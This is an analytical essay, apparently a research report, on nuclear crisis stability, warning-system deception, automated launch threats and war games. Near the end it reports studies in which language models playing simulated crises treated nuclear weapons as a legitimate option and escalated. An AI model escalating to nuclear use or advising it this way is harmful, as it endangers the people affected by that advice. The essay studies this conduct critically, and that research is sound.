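B = b + kB, or B = b ÷ (1 − k).

If b is 1 per cent, B is 2 per cent when k is 0.5 and 10 per cent when k is 0.9. A deceiver who added one percentage point to b on both sides would raise B by two points in the first case and ten in the second. If k reaches 1, the two sides keep provoking each other and B never settles.

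Both sides would be safer if they agreed to react more slowly. Schelling even finds that if they are equally likely to attack deliberately, and both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, they would do best with no warning systems at all. But neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement, because reaction time depends largely on how long officers would wait to be sure an attack was real.

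Some historical evidence suggests that k is usually small. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article in which the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. If he is right, leaders act on fear less readily than a runaway spiral requires. But none of the wars he could study began with nuclear missiles minutes from their targets.

### How sure would a leader have to be?

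The following example uses invented losses, which could stand for deaths in the leader's own country. The country loses 100 if the enemy strikes first. It loses 80 if it strikes first itself, because the enemy's surviving weapons hit back. It loses nothing if neither side strikes. If the leader thinks the enemy will attack with probability q, waiting costs 100q on average and striking costs 80. Striking first therefore pays only if

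q > 80 ÷ 100 = 80 per cent.

Schelling gives a general rule that compares the losses from two mistakes. If a country would lose 80 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, attacking an enemy who would have held back adds 80 to its losses, while waiting for one who attacks adds 20. Striking first reduces expected losses only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 80 per cent. If weapons became twice as destructive and the losses rose to 160 and 200, the threshold would still be 80 per cent.

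A warning system that can be fooled can make a first strike more tempting in two ways. A false alarm raises a leader's belief that an attack is coming. Fear that the enemy could hide a real attack from the system makes waiting look more dangerous, because an attack without warning could catch bombers on the ground and leaders in their offices. The leader may then be willing to strike first on weaker evidence.

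| Situation | Loss if struck first | Loss if striking first | Belief needed to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| The leader fears a masked attack | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| The leader expects to mask his own attack | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Most weapons on both sides would survive | 100 | 98 | 98% |

These thresholds apply to a strike made before the enemy has fired. Once the enemy's missiles are in the air, a launch can save the country's own silo-based missiles but cannot stop the incoming warheads. Suppose that launching at that point reduces the loss only from 100 to 95. Launching on a false alarm would still cost 80, so the leader should fire only if the chance of a real attack is above

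80 ÷ (80 + 5) = 94 per cent.

The 91 per cent from the crisis example would be enough for a first strike but not for a launch on warning. Someone who wanted to provoke a first strike might therefore do better to fake preparations for an attack than the attack itself. False missile tracks are also revealed as false when no warheads land, whereas a false report that a rival is arming its bombers might be believed for days, although the victim would have those days to check it.

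Leaders who know their warning system can be fooled should trust its alarms less. In the crisis example, the possibility of deception reduced the probability of a real attack after two alarms from near certainty to 50 per cent, which is below every threshold in the table. But leaders should also be less reassured by the absence of an alarm. Suppose they judge from intelligence reports that there is a 30 per cent chance an attack is under way. If the sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks, the absence of an alarm reduces that chance to about 0.4 per cent. If an enemy could mask half its attacks, the chance would still be about 18 per cent. That wouldn't justify a strike, but it would be enough to keep forces on alert and the rival worried.

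Discovering a deception can also be alarming. Engineers who find that somebody has altered data in the warning network have to ask why anyone would want it to fail. The *Introduction* to the Texas National Security Review's roundtable notes that many satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If a state attacked them to win a conventional battle, its enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

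### Why surviving weapons buy patience

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling argues that accidents do not cause war, because somebody still has to decide to attack. Deterrence must therefore work on a frightened leader as well as a calm one. The frightened leader must believe both that war is worse than peace and that starting a war is a bad way to insure against a worse one.

The way to achieve this, in Schelling's view, is to have weapons that can survive an attack. The balance between two nuclear powers is stable, he writes, only if each could still retaliate after a surprise attack by the other. He illustrates this with a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, who has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one missile with each shot. If the country starts with N missiles, the enemy must fire about

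N × log₂(N ÷ 100)

to reduce them to 100. That means 200 shots against 200 missiles, 800 against 400 and 2,400 against 800. A larger force can thus make a first strike harder even if both sides have one, which is awkward for anyone who assumes that fewer weapons always mean less danger.

Survivable weapons also allow more time to correct a false alarm, because leaders who could still retaliate after an attack can wait before responding. A rival who knows this has less reason to fear a hasty launch. Schelling uses this argument to defend keeping some bombers in the air at all times. Such patrols might cause more accidents, but they could still make an accidental war less likely, because a country with bombers safely in the air need not rush to respond.

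Even a leader with survivable weapons may have a reason to hurry, because he or she could fear being killed before giving an order. Submarines at sea cannot protect the president in Washington, and Wright and Fetter estimate that five warheads might be enough to target the American leadership.

### Who would gain by deceiving a warning system?

A state that faked an attack by its own missiles would invite retaliation. Schelling's work on brinkmanship suggests a possible reason to do it anyway. A state may deliberately create some risk of a war that neither side wants, so that its opponent backs down. Schelling lists "spoofing and harassing tactics" among the moves that make a conflict feel less controllable. He also discusses the possibility that the Soviet Union would jam American early-warning radars in peacetime.

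Jamming suits brinkmanship better than spoofing does, because brinkmanship works only if the opponent recognises the risk and knows how to end it. A successful spoof convinces the opponent that the attack is real. A state might also fake a small attack to study the response. In June 1980, within two minutes of the first false missile warnings, American bomber crews had orders to start their engines. A rival watching the bases could have learned from this, but to stage such an alarm itself, it would have had to trust the Americans to discover the error in time.

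Masking makes much more sense, but only for a state that has decided to attack or nearly has. Such a state already accepts the risk of retaliation, and hiding the attack for even a few minutes might reduce that risk. Being able to hide an attack could also influence the decision to launch one. In the table, a leader who expects masking to cut his own losses from 80 to 60 needs to be only 60 per cent sure that the enemy will attack. The most detailed example is the disguised satellite launch described earlier, which would still leave most American weapons intact.

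An attacker might also trick the other side into wasting its interceptors. Armed forces already use decoys for this in conventional war, so the motive is realistic. The tactic is less useful before a nuclear surprise attack, because a wave of decoys would put the victim on alert. The attacker could avoid giving that warning by launching cheap rockets and real missiles together, as in Wright's example of a salvo in which boost-phase defenders could not tell them apart in time.

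An attacker would need patience to dull operators with repeated false alarms. American duty officers conferred about doubtful signals so often in 1979 and 1980 that a few extra alarms might not have stood out. But the attacker could not easily tell whether the operators were becoming careless, and the alarms might lead engineers to find and repair the weakness being exploited. The study of air-traffic controllers also suggests that false alarms do little harm if people can easily check them. This deception seems plausible as part of a longer plan to attack, but its benefit is uncertain.

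### Could a third party start the war?

During the Cold War, some strategists worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a small nuclear power deliberately provokes a war between two larger ones. Schelling thought this was possible if the third party could commit a hostile act and leave it unclear who was responsible. Nobody is known to have started a nuclear war this way, and many analysts have considered the idea unworkable. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) argues that it is becoming more plausible, because a group could try to provoke nuclear states into using their weapons without having to build or steal any itself.

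A shorter version of Johnson's argument, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, includes three fictional scenarios. In one, a group carries out cyberattacks on two rival states and makes each attack look like the other state's work. In another, somebody floods social media with false satellite images of mobile missile launchers moving. In the third, a state hires hackers to plant a deepfake video in which a rival's commanders plan a surprise attack on another country. Each scenario ends in a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike, but Johnson acknowledges that people might discover the deception or that the two governments might talk to each other.

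His real example is much milder. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then dismissed the report as fiction. The case is good evidence that a senior official may react in public before checking a story, but not that he would launch missiles because of one.

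The threshold helps to explain the difference. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach the threshold of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, they would need evidence 76 times as likely to appear if an attack was coming than if it was not. A leaked video can hardly be that strong when so many people can forge one. But if officials already think the chance of attack is 50 per cent, the evidence need only be four times as likely to appear if an attack was coming. A third party would therefore have the best chance of deceiving them in an existing crisis, such as the one between India and Pakistan in 2019 that Johnson describes.

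Few third parties would have both the motive and the means. A group that wanted a nuclear war for its own sake would probably lack the skill to falsify warning data convincingly, and Johnson accepts that such an attack is likely to be beyond less sophisticated groups today. A state with the skill would usually have a lot to lose from a nuclear war. But it might try to provoke a smaller crisis, to distract a rival or draw in an ally, and misjudge how far the other two states would escalate. That seems the most plausible route to a catalytic war, although it is still unlikely.

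AI could make warning systems easier to fool, as Johnson argues, but it can't give anyone a reason to fool them. It also makes forgeries more familiar, which should make officials harder to convince.

### Could deception protect deterrence?

An attacker has to find a rival's nuclear forces to destroy them, and deception can also make that harder. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI may do more to hide weapons than to expose them. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to confuse an opponent. Such methods could help a second-strike force survive if used around mobile missiles and submarines.

 

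*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that more data would solve the attacker's problem. First, some of the data will be unreliable, and analysts need a theory of which data to ignore that does not come from the same doubtful data. Second, combining data takes computing time, and an attacker has to finish the calculation before the launchers move. Each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield, but in the worst case the work of finding the true one grows too fast for any computer to keep up.

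Lin, a researcher at Stanford, adds two qualifications. The worst case may never arise in practice, and computers can often find an approximate answer quickly. An approximate answer may be good enough for a commander in an ordinary battle, but it is much less useful for a disarming strike. If a country has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all eight is

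0.95⁸ ≈ 66 per cent,

assuming the searches are independent. That leaves a one in three chance that at least one submarine escapes and can retaliate.

Decoys make the attacker's problem worse. If a country hides 100 mobile launchers among 300 decoys that look the same, an attacker with 100 accurate warheads would on average destroy only 25 real launchers. The defender also knows its own equipment and can test its tricks in advance, while the attacker may discover them only during the strike. Lin points out that bomber crews responded to radar in much the same way, by jamming it, releasing foil and flying low.

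Predictions of perfect surveillance have a poor record. Lin quotes an American general who said in 1996 that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. In April 2026, after that period had ended, American analysts still could not tell how many of the Iranian launchers they had hit were real.

Other writers expect AI to expose nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that a race to superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, describes a more detailed scenario, set in the mid-2030s, in which AI makes satellites, interceptors and weapons research much cheaper.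 The leading country can then field the resulting systems within two to five years, faster than its rival can adapt.

The blog's best argument holds even if an attacker cannot see through decoys. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, and most countries keep many of their submarines in port, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. The rest of the scenario is much more speculative, because it assumes enormous cost reductions and sets aside the politics. Horowitz and colleagues also caution that an attacker would have to track mobile weapons continuously, since old positions are of little use in a disarming strike.

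Geist's argument therefore seems more persuasive for weapons that have already dispersed, and the blog's for weapons that have not. A country can reduce the danger to undispersed weapons by sending its launchers and submarines out in a crisis. But its rival may see this as preparation for an attack, which brings back Schelling's spiral. Decoy launchers could make matters worse, because a rival that mistakes them for real ones will think even more missiles are moving.

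Hidden weapons also deter an attacker only if he believes they are there. If his software wrongly reports with high confidence that it has found every submarine, he may attack, and the submarines it missed will survive without having deterred him. Geist's argument is strongest if military leaders understand how unreliable their information is, and the experiments on trust in machines give some reason to doubt that they always will.

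Fear of losing these weapons may also affect how states use AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. If so, even an exaggerated claim that AI can find submarines could lead a worried state to automate its response.

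### What missile defence does to the calculation

An attacker who cannot find every weapon may hope to shoot down the rest. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and its enemy's shield can stop 90. If the country fires first, 310 get through. If the enemy strikes first and leaves it with 100, as in Schelling's example, only 10 get through. The shield therefore helps its owner far more if the owner strikes first. Suppose it cut the owner's loss from 80 to 50 when the owner strikes first, but only from 100 to 95 when the owner is struck first. The threshold would then fall from 80 to 53 per cent.

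No existing shield comes close to this. According to pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If each were fired at a different missile, they would stop about 24 of the 100 surviving missiles. The blog's hypothetical shield has about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The APS estimates that a shield needs 1,600 interceptors for each missile fired at the same time, so this one would stop roughly 60 of the 100, and only if it fired almost automatically.

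The temptation to strike first also depends on what the defence protects. Schelling notes that a defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would be discouraging, while one that saved a large share of the country's bombers and missiles might be enough to deter the attack. The enemy gains less from a first strike if those weapons are protected. A defence that protects cities instead weakens the enemy's retaliation, and so may tempt the country that has it to strike first.

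Suppose a country secretly knows how to fool the enemy's missile shield. Its retaliation would work, but the enemy doesn't know that and may not be deterred. If the country revealed the trick to restore deterrence, the enemy could try to fix the weakness. A cautious country also can't be certain that its trick will work, so it may still build more missiles or plan to launch on warning. Even a shield that would fail could therefore make both sides more likely to fire early, as long as they believe it might work.

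A working missile defence could also look like an attack. Interceptors launched from the ground produce hot plumes that a rival's satellites would detect, and those fired from orbit at a North Korean missile could come down in China or Russia. An orbital interceptor might also be able to destroy satellites, including the ones that warn of an attack. A rival that saw several interceptors fire at once would have to work out whether they were meant to stop a third country's missiles or to prepare for a first strike.

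A third party could also trick an automatic shield into firing at a harmless rocket. This would not require faking a nuclear attack, and the shield's operators would have almost no time to stop it. The shot alone probably wouldn't start a war, but during a crisis it would be real evidence of hostile action, and the rival's own sensors would correctly confirm that the shield had fired.

### Facts and values

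Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about technology. Geist expects the tools for hiding weapons to keep up with the tools for finding them, while the blog predicts that the country with better AI will stay ahead. Tests of sensors against decoys could settle part of this disagreement, but states keep the most relevant results secret, and no test could show how well a disarming strike would work against a whole nuclear force.

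They also disagree about how leaders behave. The threshold assumes a leader who weighs probabilities and losses, and Schelling's first model suggests that two such leaders can tolerate a good deal of danger. Johnson doubts that people under stress and flooded with false information would reason this way. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Arms Control Today's review of his later book, describes his conclusion about deterrence based on rationality as dark. If fear affects leaders more than calculation does, k is larger and a deception is more dangerous.

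Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. A shield might save a city from a single North Korean missile while making war between larger powers slightly more likely, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the protection justifies the risk. They can also disagree about whether a country should want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack. Schelling thought it should, and even hoped that neither side would be able to find the other's submarines.

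The threshold itself depends on whose losses count. So far the leader has counted only his own country's. Suppose the enemy would also lose 100 if struck first and 80 if it struck first, and the leader gives each enemy loss a weight of w compared with one of his own. The threshold becomes

(80 + 100w) ÷ (100 + 80w).

If a leader gives enemy lives no weight (w = 0), the probability of enemy attack above which striking first reduces his expected loss is 80 per cent, as before. If he gives them half the weight of his own side's lives (w = 0.5), this threshold rises to 93 per cent. A leader who counted lives on both sides equally would expect a total loss of 180 whoever struck first, so striking first would save nobody even if he were certain the enemy was about to attack.

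## How do players and officials behave when machines compress a crisis?

Researchers have used war games and survey experiments to study how people reason in a crisis. Players in a war game act as leaders or advisers in an invented crisis. If researchers randomly assign teams to different versions, they can see which details change the teams' decisions.

### A weakness in nuclear command, or a weapon against it

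Leaders who learned that an enemy could hack their nuclear command might fire early, for fear of losing the ability to fire at all. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this idea on 580 players in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to senior professionals, and about one in six called themselves nuclear experts. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country whose equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

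The teams' instructions differed in only two ways. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The researchers described the teams' weapon and their vulnerability to the neighbour's weapon in almost the same words, with the same uncertainties.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
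|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Not supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did (at most ten teams), and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference and half the teams had it, the chance that even eight teams using nuclear weapons would all have it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. The weapon therefore seems to have changed players' choices much more than the weakness did. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is weaker evidence, because it is roughly six teams against three.

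The cyber weapon also encouraged teams to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means, such as air strikes. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable those forces, and all but four of the plans included a cyberattack. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The best evidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. The teams that had one had more reason to be confident, since their instructions said it would probably work.

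Among players whose team had only the weakness, about 60 per cent said after the first scenario that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so after the second. But some explained that they doubted their weapons would work. That is less reassuring than caution, because a leader who holds back for that reason might stop doing so once engineers had fixed the fault.

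Some teams responded to the weakness by giving launch authority to junior commanders or to a machine, so that a hacker could not prevent retaliation. In the milder scenario, one team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. Under such an order, a third party could start a nuclear war with a cyberattack that the commanders blamed on the neighbour.

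The game is better evidence about fear of losing control than about false warnings, because the cyber weapon blocked launches but did not falsify what players saw. In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that attacks that exploit people's trust in their data are the most likely to cause escalation. Her war game did not test that claim. It also had no live opponent, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be.

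### Forces that react at machine speed

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues examined speed more directly in a war game for RAND, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Both sides in the game's conventional conflict had AI and autonomous forces. To signal resolve, players changed how much their machines could do on their own. The machines' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

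A software setting is a poor signal because a rival cannot see it. The rival sees only what the machines do, and may mistake a programmed reaction for a deliberate decision. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. If one side paused its attacks as an offer to de-escalate, the other side's machines might treat the pause as an opportunity.

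Schwartz and Horowitz cite a real example of the speed problem from financial markets. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse the damage from an exchange of missiles.

The RAND game shows one way escalation could happen. It is weak evidence of how much the machines contributed to the escalation, because there was no matching game with slower forces under human control.

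A randomised study found less cause for concern. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games held in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The researchers varied what players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, knew about a rival power's use of AI, and observed no effect on their strategy. This doesn't contradict the RAND result, because knowing that a rival has AI is different from having to keep up with that AI. The games may also have been unable to detect a small effect.

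### Advisers who distrust the software

Wehsener and colleagues designed an exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology to study how advisers would treat AI in nuclear command. Participants advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The project brought together senior American officials and AI researchers. In successive rounds, the software merged data, recommended decisions and helped choose targets. One round included attacks on the decision-support software.

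Players trusted human advice more than machine advice, and often asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned the data. They worried most when they had to rely on a single system that merged several sources. Some suggested going back to the last data they trusted, but were not sure this was technically possible. Players were fairly comfortable with a program for reducing casualties, but much less comfortable with one that analysed the risk of escalation.

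Despite these doubts, players were willing to leave the systems running during the crisis, partly to measure their accuracy. A crisis is a risky time for a trial because that is when an adversary has the most to gain from feeding the software false data. Even players who meant only to test a system would find it hard to forget its warnings. In the experiments on trust described earlier, people often reversed their decisions because of random machine advice, so software may still influence players who say they distrust it.

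Policymakers and AI researchers distrusted the systems for different reasons. The policymakers were uneasy about software they found hard to understand, but could not tell whether the systems in the game were realistic. The researchers asked how the systems worked and how they had been tested. Wehsener and colleagues believe the results would have been very different without technical experts in the room. In a real crisis, a president's emergency call may not include such experts.

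The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental war games and notes that this exercise was not specifically experimental. Because the exercise had no comparison group, it cannot show which features of the software caused the distrust.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a nuclear threat works better if a machine would carry it out. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three survey experiments, with 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024.

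Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the mildest of three versions, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but made no explicit nuclear threat. In the other two, he promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had done so. Putin would make the decision himself in one of these, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Members of the public read the mildest version and one of the other two, while the MPs read all three.

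When the threat was made explicit, the share of the first public sample who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat rose from 35 to 56 per cent. Support for defying it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows what changed when a machine, instead of a person, would carry out the explicit threat.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
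|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% | 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No clear difference: 39.1%, against 38.5% | Support for defiance about 9 points lower | No clear difference: 28.2%, against 26.3% |

A change in wording explains part of the inconsistency. In the first experiment, participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later experiments because someone might be able to override a real system.

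The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them less willing to defy a threat that they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with. They may also have thought that an unprecedented danger would make it easier to justify backing down to voters. A third possibility is luck. If automation had no effect on MPs, and the three comparisons in the table were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level is

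1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent.

The public, unlike the MPs, saw a greater risk of accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith that a state would test such a system before using it. But testing for faults would not stop the hypothetical system from firing at a false track that looked like a NATO aircraft.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself push the target to back down. The numbers give some reason for doubt. Let u be the chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO defies the threat, and a the chance that it does so by mistake even if NATO complies. Backing down then reduces the danger by

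u − a.

Using the MPs' average answers, that is 12.2 points when Putin decides and 10.9 when the machine does. In the first public sample, automation raised both u and a by about the same amount, so a person who compared these risks would have no more reason to give in to the machine than to Putin, unless giving in also got the machine switched off. If the effect on behaviour is real, people may be reacting to the total danger, or to their uncertainty about it.

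### Why a state might automate anyway

The temptation to automate depends on how the benefit compares with the danger. Suppose automation makes a threat more likely to succeed by an amount S, and success is worth G. It also raises the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch by A, at a cost of L. Automation pays if

S × G > A × L.

If S is 5 percentage points and a mistaken launch would be 1,000 times as bad as success is good, automation is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake it adds, A, is less than 1 in 20,000. Engineers would need about 60,000 crisis-length trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident of that from testing alone. But a leader who assumes that testing has removed the danger would set A at almost zero and see only the benefit.

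Other drawbacks may not discourage such a leader much. Explicit nuclear threats made the British public more afraid of Russia, keener on military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons, but automating the threat did not significantly increase any of these reactions. The political benefit of a successful threat would also be immediate, while a rival's extra spending would take years to produce new weapons.

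These are reasons to expect some governments to be tempted, but the experiments measured only how the targets of a threat respond. Participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, whereas a real government would face a rival that might suspect the machine was switched off or did not exist.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, says he thinks Russia has an automated system because its leaders do not fully trust their own people to carry out a launch order. A government with that worry could want automation even if the system didn't frighten anyone. McGuire believes the United States trusts its crews, so automating would bring it substantial risk for very little benefit.

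### Crises played by language models

Some researchers now use language models, the software behind chatbots, to play the leaders. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne had models play through simulated nuclear crises over many turns. On each turn, a model had to assess the situation, forecast its opponent's action and then choose its own.

A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk page quotes the study and lists its models as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. According to the quoted passage, Claude and Gemini treated nuclear weapons as a legitimate strategic option, while GPT-5.2 also used them but tried to limit strikes to military targets and avoid cities. The commenter suspects that cheaper models partly explain the difference. Companies have since released stronger models, which may play differently.

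An article in War on the Rocks calls Payne's work thoughtful but objects to the sweeping conclusions others have drawn from it. Payne's models had specified goals and chose moves from a menu. The article reports three new cases in which models had no set goals and could describe any move they liked. The results suggested that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them, rather than because of a general disposition. Another explanation is that models learn from texts with far more reasoning about escalation than about calming a crisis. The article acknowledges that a few runs of each case cannot settle the question. The runs also cannot show whether the goals or the menu mattered, because both changed together.

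McGuire says that recent studies found AI much more prone than people to use nuclear weapons in war games. A fair comparison would need people and models to play the same game with the same goals and choices. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons, but Payne's models played a different game, so that figure is not a benchmark for them.

Model games help show what advice an official might get when asking a chatbot for options in a crisis, but the official's own assumptions can also distort that advice. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it mainly data that fitted their existing fears. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.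 VRYAN was far simpler than a language model, but officials could make the same mistake today by describing a crisis to a chatbot in alarming terms and treating its reply as independent confirmation.

### What can a game measure?

War games are best at revealing what players pay attention to and where they feel pressure. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, for example, the players' written plans show that they considered a cyberattack on nuclear command a mild option because it was secret. An analyst who thought only about the victim's likely reaction might not have expected that.

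The share of teams that launch nuclear weapons is much less informative because it depends on the script. In that game, it rose from zero to 9 per cent when the researchers made the scenario more dangerous. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, gives a more extreme example in ChinaTalk. A game designed to study how countries restore peace after a nuclear strike needs a player to launch a nuclear weapon first.

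Even a perfectly realistic game of this size could not rule out a serious danger. If none of 115 teams launches, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of a launch is below about

3 ÷ 115 = 2.6 per cent.

A real crisis with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war would be terrifying, but a game that reproduced it exactly would end without a launch about 49 times in 50.

Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable than the overall rates because every team faces the same artificial conditions, but the results may still depend on who plays. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 experimental results in which elites and the public responded in the same direction over 98 per cent of the time. On nuclear questions, however, other researchers have found fairly large gaps between the two groups, and the MPs' answers differed from the public's on both belief in the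 threat and the risk of accidents.

Thomas Schelling recalled that players could become so absorbed that a game seemed real, or like something that could become real. But realism also depends on how decisions are made. Teams in the game by Schneider and colleagues decided as groups, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. An American president's advisers can argue against a launch but cannot overrule one.

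## What would give people more time or better grounds to check?

An American president's advisers cannot overrule a launch order, but they could help prevent a mistaken one if they had more time to examine the warning or better evidence to show the president. A state can make some of these improvements alone, but others require cooperation from a rival, which may itself be trying to fool the warning system.

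### Giving up launch on warning

Deciding in advance to launch only after enemy warheads have exploded would gain the most time. People could then keep checking until the predicted impact, when a purely electronic deception would be exposed because no warheads would explode. If a deceiver had stretched the average checking time to 6 minutes, the earlier formula for unresolved alarms implies that 14 per cent would still be unresolved after 12 minutes, but only 0.7 per cent after 30.

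A US president could order the military to give up the option of launching under attack, without a treaty or new equipment. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on that option, but he kept it, and the United States still has it.

The main objection is that waiting could invite an attack. An enemy who knows the silo-based missiles will stay in place can plan to destroy them, but gains little by hitting empty silos. To weigh this, take the losses from the earlier example, in which launching on warning cuts the loss in a real attack from 100 to 95, and launching on a false warning costs 80. Let r be the yearly chance of a real attack, f the yearly chance of a false warning convincing enough to launch on, and d the amount by which the option reduces the yearly chance of attack. Keeping the option is worthwhile if

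100d + 5r > 80f.

If the option deters nobody (d is zero), it is worthwhile only if real attacks are more than 16 times as common as convincing false warnings. But if f is 1 in 10,000, lowering the yearly chance of attack by even about 1 in 12,500 is enough to make the option worthwhile.

Nobody can measure d or f that precisely, so the argument depends on judgment. For the United States, d is probably tiny, because an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face the submarines. The objection is stronger for a state with few submarines at sea, such as China.

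A president could also privately decide to wait while keeping the public ambiguity that Hays describes. This would preserve most of the deterrent effect and remove most of the danger from false warnings. But a frightened president could abandon a private rule in seconds, and rivals who didn't know about it would have no reason to relax.

### Lowering alert levels

Physical obstacles to launch are harder to undo than a rule. Crews can remove warheads from missiles or lock a safety switch inside each silo, so that the missiles take hours or days to make ready again. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty. The 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming missiles at each other achieved much less, because crews can re-aim the missiles very quickly.

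The drawback is that the silo-based missiles could not respond quickly to a real attack. In a crisis, both sides might also race to make their missiles ready to launch again, and each could mistake the other's work for preparation to strike. The side that finished first might be tempted to attack before the other was ready. Keeping some submarines ready to fire would reduce that temptation, because attacking first would not disarm the other side.

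Checking compliance would require inspectors, because satellite images cannot show whether a switch is locked. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, provided for inspections, but it expired in February 2026.

### Making sure somebody survives

Protecting leaders would ease their fear of being killed before they can give an order. Wright and Fetter doubt that the command post reportedly under the White House would survive a direct hit from a large warhead. They suggest that in a crisis the United States could move a successor to a secure site, as it reportedly does during the State of the Union address, and brief that person on prepared responses. An attacker who expected someone with launch authority to survive would have less to gain, and the president would have less reason to rush.

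Chris McGuire, the former State Department specialist, told ChinaTalk that the United States has already planned extensively for an attack on its leaders. If he is right, much of the remaining work is to convince rivals that these plans exist.

This would cost little compared with new weapons, but moving a successor during a crisis could look like preparation for war. Keeping one away from Washington at all times would avoid this. It would be harder to prevent a false warning from deceiving the successor too. A successor alone in a bunker with a list of prepared strikes would be in much the same position as the Soviet officer in the Perimeter system, and so would need to see the sensor data directly.

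Wright and Fetter also propose measures against weapons disguised as satellites. The United States, Russia and China could agree to give strict notice of satellite launches during a crisis. At the 2025 rate, Russia and China would launch about nine rockets in 30 days, few enough for analysts to examine each one. The United States could also announce that in a crisis it would shoot down satellites launched without two days' notice.

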